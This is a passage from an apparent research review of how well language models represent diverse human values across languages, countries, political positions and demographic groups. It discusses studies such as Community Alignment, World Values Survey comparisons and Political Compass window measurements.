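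Moondra and colleagues also selected portfolios of models, and report that a portfolio of six covers about twice as many votes as the top six models in the overall ranking. Calculating this coverage requires guessing how each voter would have judged models they never saw. The figures for the two lists also don't appear to be comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both but covers 16 percent of votes on its own in one and 11 percent in the other.

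A single ranking can also serve minorities better than the current one does. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes six models, a to f, that 60 percent of people rank in that order and 40 percent rank in reverse. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top, the three models the minority likes least. The paper also constructs a population with the same pairwise totals in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

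They propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models fails it if more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In their example, the top three fail because 40 percent of people, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. The standard is lenient for short lists. In the 100-person example, a list of the balanced and secular replies passes because only 35 people, fewer than half, prefer the traditional one.

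Haghtalab and colleagues designed ranking methods that come close to meeting the standard at every length of list. They tested these methods on a simulated population based on Arena's votes, with 20 models and a cluster of users for each of 20 types of prompt. Within a cluster, rankings at a greater Kendall distance from the central ranking were less likely. The new methods passed every test. The Bradley–Terry list failed at lengths of four and five when users stayed very close to the central rankings, only at five when they varied more, and never when they varied most.

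These failures are much milder than a portfolio's apparent gain from 21 to 96 percent suggests. However, clusters based on prompt type could miss disagreements between speakers of different languages. The new methods also cannot run on Arena's existing votes, because they must choose which models each user compares and need several comparisons per user.

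## Differences between languages and between countries

On Arena, people who wrote in different languages ranked the models differently. They may have wanted different things, or some models may simply write better in some languages than in others. Separating such explanations means asking three questions:

1. Do people differ more between countries or within them?
2. Do a model's answers change with the language of the prompt?
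3. If the answers change, do they move closer to what speakers of that language think?

A model could pass the second test and fail the third. For example, its answers in Hindi might differ sharply from its answers in English without being any closer to Indian opinion.

### People in the same country and in different countries

Let B be the variance of the country averages and W the average variance among people in the same country. If every country has the same number of people in the sample, the share of the total variation that lies between countries is

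B / (B + W)

Suppose people in one country give an average answer of 3 on a ten-point scale and people in another give an average of 7, with a standard deviation of 3 in each. The variance between the countries (B) is 4 and the variance within them (W) is 9, so only 31 percent of the total variance lies between the countries. The other 69 percent lies within them, and a comparison of national averages misses it.

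National averages in the World Values Survey differ widely on some questions and very little on others. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compares 11 countries, including Brazil, China, Egypt, Germany and the United States. The standard deviation of the national averages was 59 percent of their mean on whether homosexuality can be justified, and 7 percent on the importance of family. The average over 39 questions was 21 percent, which is probably high for the survey as a whole because the researchers deliberately included ten ethical questions on which countries differ strongly.

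The same positions also tend to be popular in different countries. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, calculated the share of people in each country who favoured particular positions on topics including work, family, religion and politics. They compared countries where people speak English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese. For most pairs of countries, the correlation between these shares was between 0.7 and 0.95.

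In the five-country survey of chatbot answers, Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within each country but almost no difference between countries. This is compatible with the large national differences in the World Values Survey, because judging whether abortion can be justified is very different from judging answers to a request for dinner ideas.

Random choices by participants cannot easily explain why the countries looked so alike. If each person's score were the average of three random choices, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 0.24. The average of 3,000 such scores would have a standard error of 0.004, so a gap of 0.02 between two countries would be detectable. Some random choices would shrink a real gap between countries but would not hide a large one. The lack of large national differences is therefore a more reliable result than the amount of disagreement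 within each country, part of which could come from random choices.

However, the scores do not capture one clear national difference. Americans chose Llama's default response 61 percent of the time and Indians only 35 percent. When people rejected the default, they made similar choices across countries. Indians may have liked the content of the default less, or it may have read less well after translation into Hindi. Comparing Indian participants who read the answers in English with those who read them in Hindi would help distinguish these explanations.

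### How answers change with the language of the prompt

The 41 percent estimate applies only to English. Zhang and colleagues found that responses in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned less towards secular-rational and self-expression values and were somewhat more spread out. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

They illustrate the shift with Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to a paper on Wikipedia. The English version praises inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi version lists numbered benefits, such as free access that removes economic barriers, reliable information and time saved. The Hindi version is closer to survival values in that it stresses practical and economic benefits, though few readers would say it expresses a different worldview.

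The judge was almost as accurate on the prepared answers in Hindi (about 88 and 80 percent on the two dimensions) as in English (89 and 80 percent), so a general failure to understand Hindi is an unlikely explanation. Possibly, weaker models write plainer, more list-like Hindi, and the judge scores plainness as if it expressed a value.

Labat and colleagues tested language more carefully, using survey questions that professional survey teams had translated into eight European languages. They gave every model 720 versions of each question in each language, so they could distinguish differences between languages from the effects of option order and formatting. The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's most common answer in each language.

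| Statement | Languages in which it agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need a job to develop their talents | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Children have a duty to care for ailing parents | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Work should come before spare time | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Employers should favour men when jobs are scarce | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Same-sex couples are equally good parents | 8 | 0 | 0 |

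They measured the effect of language as *mutual information*, which is how much less uncertain a model's response R becomes once the language L is known:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a model always agreed in four languages and always disagreed in the other four, its answer would have an entropy of 1 bit overall and 0 bits once the language was known, so the mutual information would be 1 bit. Mutual information averaged 0.56 bits across the seven most consistent models for the question about jobs and talents, but only 0.12 bits for the one about favouring men.

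Averaged over all 24 questions, language accounted for roughly a sixth to a third of the variation in each model's answers. The order of the options mattered about as much. In raw bits, order was more informative than language for four of the seven models, but Labat and colleagues ranked language first after adjusting for there being 120 orders and only eight languages.

They suggest that training models to be harmless has made their answers the same everywhere on gender, homosexuality and the environment, but less so on work and family duties. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by comparing a model before and after such training.

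Part of the difference between languages may be inconsistency in the models' answers. Rystrøm and colleagues repeatedly asked models to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic, and checked whether the imagined opinions stayed the same across attempts. Resampled groups of real respondents had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with each other, and the models' repeated attempts had lower ones. The models were especially inconsistent in languages other than English. A researcher who asked once in Danish and once in English could mistake this inconsistency for a cultural difference.

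### Whether answers move closer to a language's speakers

*LLMs and Cultural Values* has the most detailed evidence on the third question. The study gave ten models 63 questions in 11 languages and paired each language with one country, such as Hindi with India and Arabic with Egypt. Thirty-nine questions came from the World Values Survey and 24 from a survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared national cultures. The models answered in three main conditions: in the local language as "a human", in the local language as a person from the country, and in English as a person from the country. The researchers ran each prompt up to 12 times with different settings. They collected 332,640 responses, including those from a fourth condition that they mostly set aside.

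They set it aside because models given no perspective sometimes answered as people and sometimes as machines. When asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes said it was very important and sometimes said that, as an artificial intelligence, it did not need leisure.

For each question, the researchers correlated the models' answers across the 11 countries with people's average answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the models' answers rose and fell from country to country exactly as people's did. Changing only the prompt's language gave an average correlation of 0.10 on Hofstede's six dimensions and 0.23 on the 23 World Values Survey questions with enough variation to compare. Naming the country in an English prompt gave 0.53 and 0.44, while naming it in a local-language prompt gave only 0.28 and 0.38. With only 11 countries, chance could easily produce any single correlation below about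 0.6, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any one question or model.

The researchers also correlated a model's answers to all 23 questions with the average answers in one country. The last column below shows how well the same local-language answers matched those of people in the United States.

| Country and language | Match with the country, English prompt | Match with the country, local language | Match with the US, local language |
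|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Turkey, Turkish | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Iran, Farsi | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| China, Chinese | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Russia, Russian | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Japan, Japanese | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Netherlands, Dutch | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Germany, German | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

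Using the local language improved the match in eight of the ten countries, but usually not by enough. Models' answers in Hindi were still much closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion. The shift in answers was also not very specific to the language. Answers in Arabic matched Indian opinion slightly better than answers in Hindi did, and answers in Hindi matched Chinese opinion better than answers in Chinese did.

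Models from American, European and Chinese companies all tended to answer like people in the same four countries: Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. People in these countries give similar answers to one another, so a model that resembles one group will tend to resemble the others. That makes it hard to attribute the pattern to American influence alone. The choice of training languages can't fully explain it either. Meta fine-tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet the model's answers matched those from the Netherlands and Japan much better than those from India and Brazil.

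Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, reached a more favourable conclusion about language. They asked eight models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They scored each estimate by its distance from the actual distribution:

Alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, here the average number of steps responses would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. If a model splits its estimate evenly between the first two of four options, while people split evenly between the second and third, every response has to move one step, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

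The researchers tested eight languages across ten countries, each of which the World Values Survey had polled in a single language. They compared prompts in English with prompts in the local language under three conditions: no further guidance, an instruction to answer as someone from the country, and that instruction plus examples of real responses. Prompting in the local language improved the match in more than 82 percent of the 240 comparisons. The table gives averages over the eight models.

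| Prompt | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.877 |

The gains are consistent but small. If every question had four options, switching from English to Chinese would have reduced the average error from about 0.56 to 0.49 of a step. For GPT-5, the newest of the models, switching languages added only 0.003 for China and 0.0001 for Germany once the prompt named the country.

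Both studies found that the local language usually helps a little. Their results differ on whether it still helps when the prompt names the country, but they measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked models to estimate the spread of opinion in a country and scored how close the estimate was, whereas *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked for one answer and checked whether it varied between countries as people's answers do. An estimate that is spread more evenly across the possible answers can come closer to many countries' distributions without following the differences between them. Liu and colleagues later found this problem with Mongolia, where opinion is very evenly split. An even spread now seems a simpler explanation for DeepSeek-R1's surprisingly close match to Mongolia in the 2025 study than their earlier suggestion that the model might have learned about the country from regional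 media.

They also used a demanding benchmark, the average distribution of answers across all the countries. In most countries, this average was closer to people's opinions than DeepSeek-R1's English estimates were, especially in developing countries such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

Models that are better at a language do not reliably match local opinion better. Rystrøm and colleagues compared language ability with cultural match in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma, the models that scored better on language tests also matched local opinion better. Among three successive OpenAI models, better language scores went with a worse match or had no clear relationship to it, except in English. Each family had only three models, so the contrast could be due to other changes between versions.

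They found that a model's consistency predicted its cultural match better than its language ability did. This is partly arithmetic. If repeated answers from a model correlate at 0.36 and repeated samples of people correlate at 0.81, the correlation between the model and the people should be at most about √(0.36 × 0.81), or 0.54, even if their underlying opinions are identical. Making a model more consistent can therefore raise its measured match with Danes without changing its average answers.

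In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) examined the distances between countries. They asked GPT-4o-mini how far various acts could be justified, using the original wording and languages of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model answered each question ten times in each language. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of people who took the survey in each language.

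The model's answers varied between languages, but languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same language families. The variation also did not reproduce the differences between countries. The gap between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries and the rest of the world was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. Differences within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

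The pattern depended on the topic:

- On bribery, tax cheating and similar acts, the model condemned almost everything in every language, and national differences nearly vanished.
- On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and other personal matters, its answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries.
- On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, it was more permissive than people outside the WEIRD countries.
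- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

The method inevitably misses some differences between countries, because those that share a language receive nearly the same model answers. A model given only a question in Spanish cannot distinguish Argentina from Chile. The study also tested only one small model, from 2024. Even so, its main result agrees with the two 2025 studies, in which models matched Western countries better than most others.

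The results are harder to apply to chatbot answers about everyday matters. If preferences for these answers are as similar between countries as Zhang and colleagues found, the shift in Hindi brought some models closer to the average Indian, but also closer to the average American and Italian. Giving each language its own default response would then improve coverage only a little, because someone who wants a traditional answer is about as likely to write in Italian as in Hindi.

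### Asking in several languages to widen the range

A researcher or developer can also ask a model the same question in several languages and pool the answers. This can widen the range of answers even if those in each language poorly match its speakers' preferences.

Pooling could only raise coverage under the rule behind the 41 percent estimate, because that rule takes the lowest score from any run. If one model scored lower in Hindi than every model did in English, more people would count as covered, but an English-speaking user would still never see the Hindi answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest *backtranslation*, in which a model writes an answer in another language and then translates it for the user or annotator, as a possible remedy. They leave testing it to future work.

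The results of *LLMs and Cultural Values* suggest that the gain would depend heavily on the topic. The table shows the standard deviation of the answers for the 11 countries divided by their mean.

| Question | People | Models, language changed | Models, country named in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can homosexuality be justified? | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Can suicide be justified? | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
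| Can casual sex be justified? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Can abortion be justified? | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| How important is religion? | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average of 39 questions | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

On average, changing the language produced about three-quarters as much variation as there was between people's national averages, and almost as much as naming the country did. But it produced very little variation on abortion and homosexuality, where countries disagree strongly. Labat and colleagues also found that the effect of language depended on the question. Across eight languages, the answers included agreement, neutrality and disagreement on whether people need a job to develop their talents, but were all the same on whether employers should favour men.

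On suicide, the models' answers varied almost as much between languages as people's did between countries, but the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.08. The differences between languages therefore bore little relation to the differences between countries. Combining the answers from all the languages would widen the range on this question, but a developer who assumed that a model's answer in Turkish reflected the views of people in Turkey would often be wrong.

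These figures are about national averages, so they provide little evidence on whether pooling would cover the disagreement within each country. Outputs in ten languages might reproduce the average view of ten countries and still miss most of the views held within any one of them.

Asking for variety directly may work better than adding languages. When Zhang and colleagues asked models in English to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets that contained a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 percent. The instruction did not mention either value. Only a comparison using the same prompts would show whether adding more languages improves on this.

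### Who the samples leave out

The five-country survey includes no country in Africa, the Middle East, or East or Southeast Asia. An Indian whose first language is Tamil or Bengali had to use Hindi or English, so the Indian sample may be poor evidence of what people want when they write to a chatbot in their own language.

YouGov interviews its panels online, so people without internet access could not take part. Matching the sample to the population on education and region does not solve this, because a farmer with little schooling who is online may want different things from one who isn't. The problem is probably greatest in India. It matters more for claims about all Indian adults than for claims about current chatbot users, who are online by definition.

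The preference dataset that accompanies the survey is less representative. Its 3,603 annotators came from the same five countries but were recruited through a data-labelling company. The researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 people on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education and region, which they had also matched in the survey. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, far more than in earlier datasets, but these cover only four languages.

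Studies based on the World Values Survey cover more countries, since its latest wave included 66 countries and regions and more than 50 languages. The survey still misses many smaller languages because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the organisers translate the questionnaire into languages that are the first language of at least 15 percent of a country's population. It also omits some of the most divisive questions in certain countries. People in Egypt were not asked about homosexuality, prostitution, casual sex or sex before marriage, so comparisons with Egyptian opinion leave out topics on which models might match it worst.

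Practical constraints further limit which languages and models a study can compare. Labat and colleagues used only European languages because their source had reliable translations for those. *LLMs and Cultural Values* needed native speakers to check each translation, and even the official survey translations were not always equivalent. The English questionnaire asks about "having casual sex", while the Arabic one asks about sex outside a formal or marital relationship, so a model may answer them differently because the questions differ. Rystrøm and colleagues also had to drop versions of Llama and Mistral that did not follow the instructions or always replied in English.

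This research almost entirely overlooks people who belong to no single national category. Most of the studies use language as a stand-in for country, which researchers generally admit is a simplification. To keep the comparison clean, Liu and colleagues tested language only in countries where the World Values Survey had used a single questionnaire language, which excluded multilingual countries such as Singapore. A woman who grew up in Turkey, lives in Berlin and writes to a chatbot in German would count as German in a study that infers culture from language. If she took part in a national survey, her answers would be included in the German average. Neither method can show whether a model's German or Turkish answers are closer to what she wants.

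## What the uncovered part consists of

Suppose a grieving user wants a religious reply and no model gives her one. This could happen for several reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The models may be able to write a religious reply but do so only when asked. They may refuse or write something secular even when asked. They may write a religious reply so stereotyped that no believer would want it. Or the researchers may have scored how religious the replies were, when she mainly wanted one that didn't pretend to share her grief.

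| Why the wanted answer is missing | What a test would find | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives it only on request | A simple instruction produces it | Collecting more varied candidate answers and training on people's choices among them |
| The model will not argue for it | A direct request produces a refusal or a different position | A change of policy if the developer intended this, or better training if not |
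| The model misrepresents it | The model produces an answer, but people who hold the view reject it | Answers and corrections from those people |
| The researchers' scale does not register it | People describe it in their own words, but no score reflects it | New questions for people, before any change to the model |

A gap can also come from noise in people's scores, in which case none of these remedies would help.

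### Answers that models give only on request

In the five-country survey, the uncovered part consists largely of answers that models can write, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote every answer that participants could choose. Noise aside, people fell outside the models' region because they preferred answers that a language model had written. The other three explanations could hardly affect the 41 percent figure directly, since participants could not choose an answer that Llama had refused to write or a better portrayal of their values than Llama gave.

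A request does not have to name the missing values to elicit them more often. Zhang and colleagues implemented negatively correlated sampling by asking for four responses that "represent diverse values". This instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 percent.

In temperature sampling, each answer is generated independently, so nothing discourages the model from repeating itself. Here the model writes all four answers in a single reply, so it predicts each one from text that includes the earlier ones. When GPT-4o answered the procrastinating user this way, it suggested in one answer that she might need a break and offered in another to talk through the task. In a third, it recommended starting for just five minutes and warned that chatting could be another way to delay. In the last, it told her that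 life isn't all about productivity.

The instruction probably makes traditional answers more common, in addition to keeping similar answers apart, as the method's name suggests. If 60 percent of four-answer sets contain at least one traditional answer, then at least 15 percent of all answers are traditional (0.6 out of every four). Under temperature sampling, the share could have been as low as 4 percent. If a model gave traditional answers 15 percent of the time on every prompt, four independent draws would include at least one in about 48 percent of sets (1 − 0.85⁴). Much of the improvement may therefore come from asking for other values.

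Even with the instruction, 40 percent of sets had no traditional answer and 47 percent had no survival answer. The models may still have been able to write such answers, since four answers can reflect diverse values without including either kind.

### Training on more varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a preference. They took the opening prompts of PRISM conversations, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and made three versions of the dataset:

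- four answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, sampled independently at a temperature of 1
- the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models at a temperature of 1
- four answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, written together with the diversity instruction

For each of the four values, a model judge compared the candidates in pairs and marked the one that expressed the value most strongly as the preferred answer. The researchers then tried to teach these preferences to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In *prompt steering*, they left the model unchanged and put ten prompts with their preferred answers into its instructions. The other three methods used supervised fine-tuning, either alone or followed by direct preference optimization or group relative policy optimization.

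The win rate is how often the judge found the adapted model's answer expressed the value more strongly than the original model's, apparently with ties counted as half. A rate of 50 percent means no change. The table gives the range over both models and, for fine-tuning, all three methods.

| Value | Method | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
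| Traditional | Prompt steering | 49–51% | 51–52% | 53–59% |
| Traditional | Fine-tuning | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 40–43% | 49–52% | 43–53% |
| Survival | Fine-tuning | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |
| Secular-rational | Prompt steering | 50% | 50% | 54–56% |
| Secular-rational | Fine-tuning | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Self-expression | Prompt steering | 58–61% | 55–56% | 77–86% |
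| Self-expression | Fine-tuning | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |

The results for Llama 3.3 70B are the best evidence that the model could already produce answers expressing the missing values. It wrote the candidates in both the first and third versions of the dataset. When fine-tuned on answers it had written independently, it won 50 to 62 percent of comparisons on traditional values and 52 to 58 percent on survival values. When fine-tuned on answers it had written together, it won 71 to 82 percent on traditional values and 78 to 88 percent on survival values. One model's varied answers also worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models, which suggests that asking for variety is more effective than adding models.

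Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning as raising win rates from near chance to around 70 to 90 percent, but the improvement was less uniform than that suggests. For secular-rational values, the highest rate was 70 percent, because the original models' answers already leaned toward those values and there was less to gain. If the published standard errors come from the 608 test prompts, about three-quarters of the comparisons for one of these models were ties. Training on the original PRISM answers also helped somewhat for survival values, producing win rates of 60 to 65 percent.

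Prompt steering was weak for every value except self-expression. For survival values, the 8B model's win rate was 43 percent with the varied candidates and 49 percent with the original PRISM answers, so variety did not help here. Llama could write survival answers when the researchers named the dimension, but ten examples of preferred answers were not enough for either model to infer the imagined user's preferences. A chatbot that relied on a user's past choices might have the same difficulty.

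One difference in the training settings could exaggerate the benefit of variety. Models trained on independent answers with group relative policy optimization tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often had to keep the models closer to their starting versions, which also limits how much they can learn. But varied candidates still had an advantage where the settings were the same. For traditional values, the win rate with the 8B model was 83 percent using varied candidates and 51 percent using independent answers. With the 70B model, the rates were 79 and 62 percent.

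Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. The usual candidates failed to teach two broad dimensions, which is enough to show that they are inadequate, but success on the same two does not show that negatively correlated sampling would help with other preferences. The experiment also had no human raters, so it showed that a model can learn to write answers that a judge labels traditional, but not that people with traditional values would like them.

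### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 human annotators. In the first turn of each conversation, the annotator chose among one default response and three answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written together through negatively correlated sampling. In later turns, all four answers came from this method. Annotators used both prepared prompts and their own, and explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so Community Alignment is more useful for studying individuals.

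The annotators are less varied than the answers. The researchers wanted each country's sample to match its users of generative AI on age, gender, education and ethnicity, but recruitment fell well short. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69 percent of annotators were men. India, France and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity, so the researchers relied on substitutes such as language or immigration status. A second round of recruitment targeted groups the first had missed.

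Education was the hardest to balance. All the annotators needed some English because the instructions were in English and the company checked their written explanations in English. About 77 percent of the American annotators had completed post-secondary education, and the demographically balanced subset was almost exactly as educated. Politics was also uneven, with 33 percent of American annotators calling themselves left-leaning and 17 percent right-leaning. If less educated or more conservative people are more likely to prefer traditional or survival answers, people with those preferences are probably underrepresented. In that case, the dataset offers better candidate answers but still has too few of the people most likely to choose them.

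The prepared prompts also avoid many topics on which people's values differ. Llama wrote them under instructions to exclude politics, health, human rights and several other subjects, although annotators could raise these in their own prompts. Because Llama also wrote all the candidate answers, any answer that it refuses to write or writes badly is missing from the dataset.

### Training a model to mention more viewpoints

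Another way to bring out views that a model rarely expresses is to reward it for including them in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this with a dataset of 30,781 situations, such as playing video games when there is no work to do. Each comes with at least five distinct perspectives, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. The trained model first lists perspectives and then summarises them in ordinary prose. Each answer earns a reward with three parts:

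Reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the list matches, and each item in the list can match only one of them. Uniqueness is the share of the list that remains after merging near-duplicates. The reward for each rises in steps. For example, an answer that lists eight perspectives, matches five of the ten reference perspectives and has one near-duplicate earns 0.9 for coverage and 0.2 for uniqueness. Without the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training as the model padded them to match more perspectives.

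A separate model estimated how fully each answer expressed the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B scored 27 out of 100 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 47 after training. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39 with the prompt alone. The trained model did not need to be asked for multiple perspectives, but its prompt still requested a "structured comprehensive analysis" and the model's opinions, unlike a typical everyday question.

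The reference perspectives limit what the training can add. Because a language model wrote nearly all of them, the reward mostly teaches a small model to mention views that another model could already produce. Some of these views may not matter to many people. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model lists ten perspectives on video games, including a right to privacy. Matching such items raises measured coverage, but readers have to read through them to find the views that people actually hold.

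*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning* also tested its models on the 60 questions of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge predicting the human ratings. Under the benchmark's original prompt, the judge rates how far the whole answer represents a participant. The paper changed the prompt so that the judge checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective matching the participant's view. With the changed prompt, training raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.34 to 0.43, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44.

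These scores cannot be compared with the average of 0.39 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues obtained from human ratings, and the researchers themselves say the changed prompt measures something different. A user can count as covered under the new prompt if an answer presents her view alongside nine others, even if she would say the answer as a whole does not represent her. The results show that training makes models mention more viewpoints. It is still unknown whether the people who hold those viewpoints would feel better represented, and only their ratings could settle it.

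### Positions that models will not argue for

Asking for varied answers will not help if the model refuses to express a view. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi looked for such limits by asking 27 models to write short essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. Each model wrote with no assigned role and in eight extreme roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. Its ratings matched those of human raters on 90 percent of 248 test essays.

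The ratings put each role at a point on the compass, and the area these points enclose is the model's *window*. The window would be close to 100 percent for a model that could argue convincingly from every corner, and near zero for one that wrote much the same essay whatever its role. The table shows how the windows changed between versions.

| Developer | Share of the compass inside the window |
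|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2: 1.7%; Llama 3.1: 14.8%; Llama 4: 50.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 23.6%; GPT-4: 45.1%; GPT-4o: 56.8%; GPT-5 mini: 62.5% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 29.0%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 29.7%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 67.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1: 0.3%; Claude 3 Haiku: 48.3%; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 51.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B: 51.8%; Qwen 3: 21.4% |

Most windows grew, but some models' default positions moved further from the centre. On a scale from −10 to 10, where negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, GPT-4o's default was −0.4 economic and −3.2 social. GPT-5 mini had a wider window, but its default was −6.2 economic and −6.3 social. It would probably be more likely than GPT-4o to give an opposing view when asked for one, but its answers would be more one-sided when the user didn't ask for a particular view. As windows widen, more of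 the uncovered part consists of views that models express only on request.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the positions outside a model's window as ones it is unwilling or unable to present, but their method cannot distinguish unwillingness from inability. Two of their results suggest that inability accounts for many of these positions. Qwen 7B had a window of 12.2 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for the 32B version, and Alibaba is unlikely to have had a much stricter policy for the smaller model. Model size may also explain part of the increase in the window between Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, which had 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

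Most models also failed to present either authoritarian positions or ones that are economically right-wing and socially liberal. A developer might want its model to avoid arguing for authoritarian rule, but has little reason to block the case for low taxes and personal freedom. The models may have confused that case with conservatism, or the scoring may make that quadrant of the political compass hard to reach.

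A better test would separate explicit refusals from essays that argue for the wrong position, and would check whether the model can recognise the position when somebody else argues for it. Dierking and colleagues' models got better at taking a requested side once they had learned to recognise it. A model that recognises a position but declines to argue for it is more likely to be following a learned rule, which its developer could change.

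The size of a window is also only a rough guide to how many people are left out, because it measures an area on a diagram, and few people may hold the views in some parts of the diagram. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi used one prompt format and, for nearly all models, a temperature of zero, so their results cannot show how much a window would change with different wording. They also didn't measure how good the arguments were, so a model could get credit for reaching the authoritarian corner with an essay that authoritarians would reject.

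### Groups that models misrepresent

Models often answer on behalf of a group in ways its members would not recognise. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models given a persona sometimes replaced its stated position with a stereotype of its demographic group. For example, a model asked to write as an elderly churchgoer who supports legal abortion might argue against it because most people would expect her to oppose it. Such a model can write opinions on both sides, but it leaves out people whose views are unusual for their group.

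*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measured how strongly models tie opinions to group membership. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in American survey respondents' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' simulated answers. The exaggeration was even greater for confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5 percent of the real variation and up to 67 percent of the simulated variation.

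Other studies describe the opposite problem, in which simulated people are too alike. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), a large earlier study found that models' simulated versions of real people varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and attributes it to training that rewards common expressions over rare ones. In one example, a model picked the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but picked other numbers much less often than people did.

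Both problems can come from the same error, which is making members of a group too similar. Suppose the variance between political groups on some question is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so that group membership explains 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, of the total. If a model gets every group's average right but reduces the variance within groups to 0.5, membership explains 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. Politics then seems to predict a person's views much better than it does, even though the groups are no further apart.

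This cannot explain every result, because models sometimes make the groups themselves too similar. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) selected pairs of demographic groups whose answers differed substantially, and found that models often gave very similar answers for both. Distortions may also be worse for some groups. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models wrote self-descriptions as people from different backgrounds. The descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied and relied more on words that set the group apart.

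*Demographic Pluralism* tries to restore the variation within groups without using any survey answers. For a question and a country, the method first chooses relevant characteristics. It always includes age and gender, and may add education, religion or ethnicity. It then works through four steps:

1. List the possible combinations of characteristics and remove those that a model considers implausible.
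2. Have a model write a persona for each remaining group, followed by several different perspectives that people in the group might have.
3. Have a model estimate, from each perspective, how likely a person is to choose each survey answer.
4. Average the estimates within each group, then across groups.

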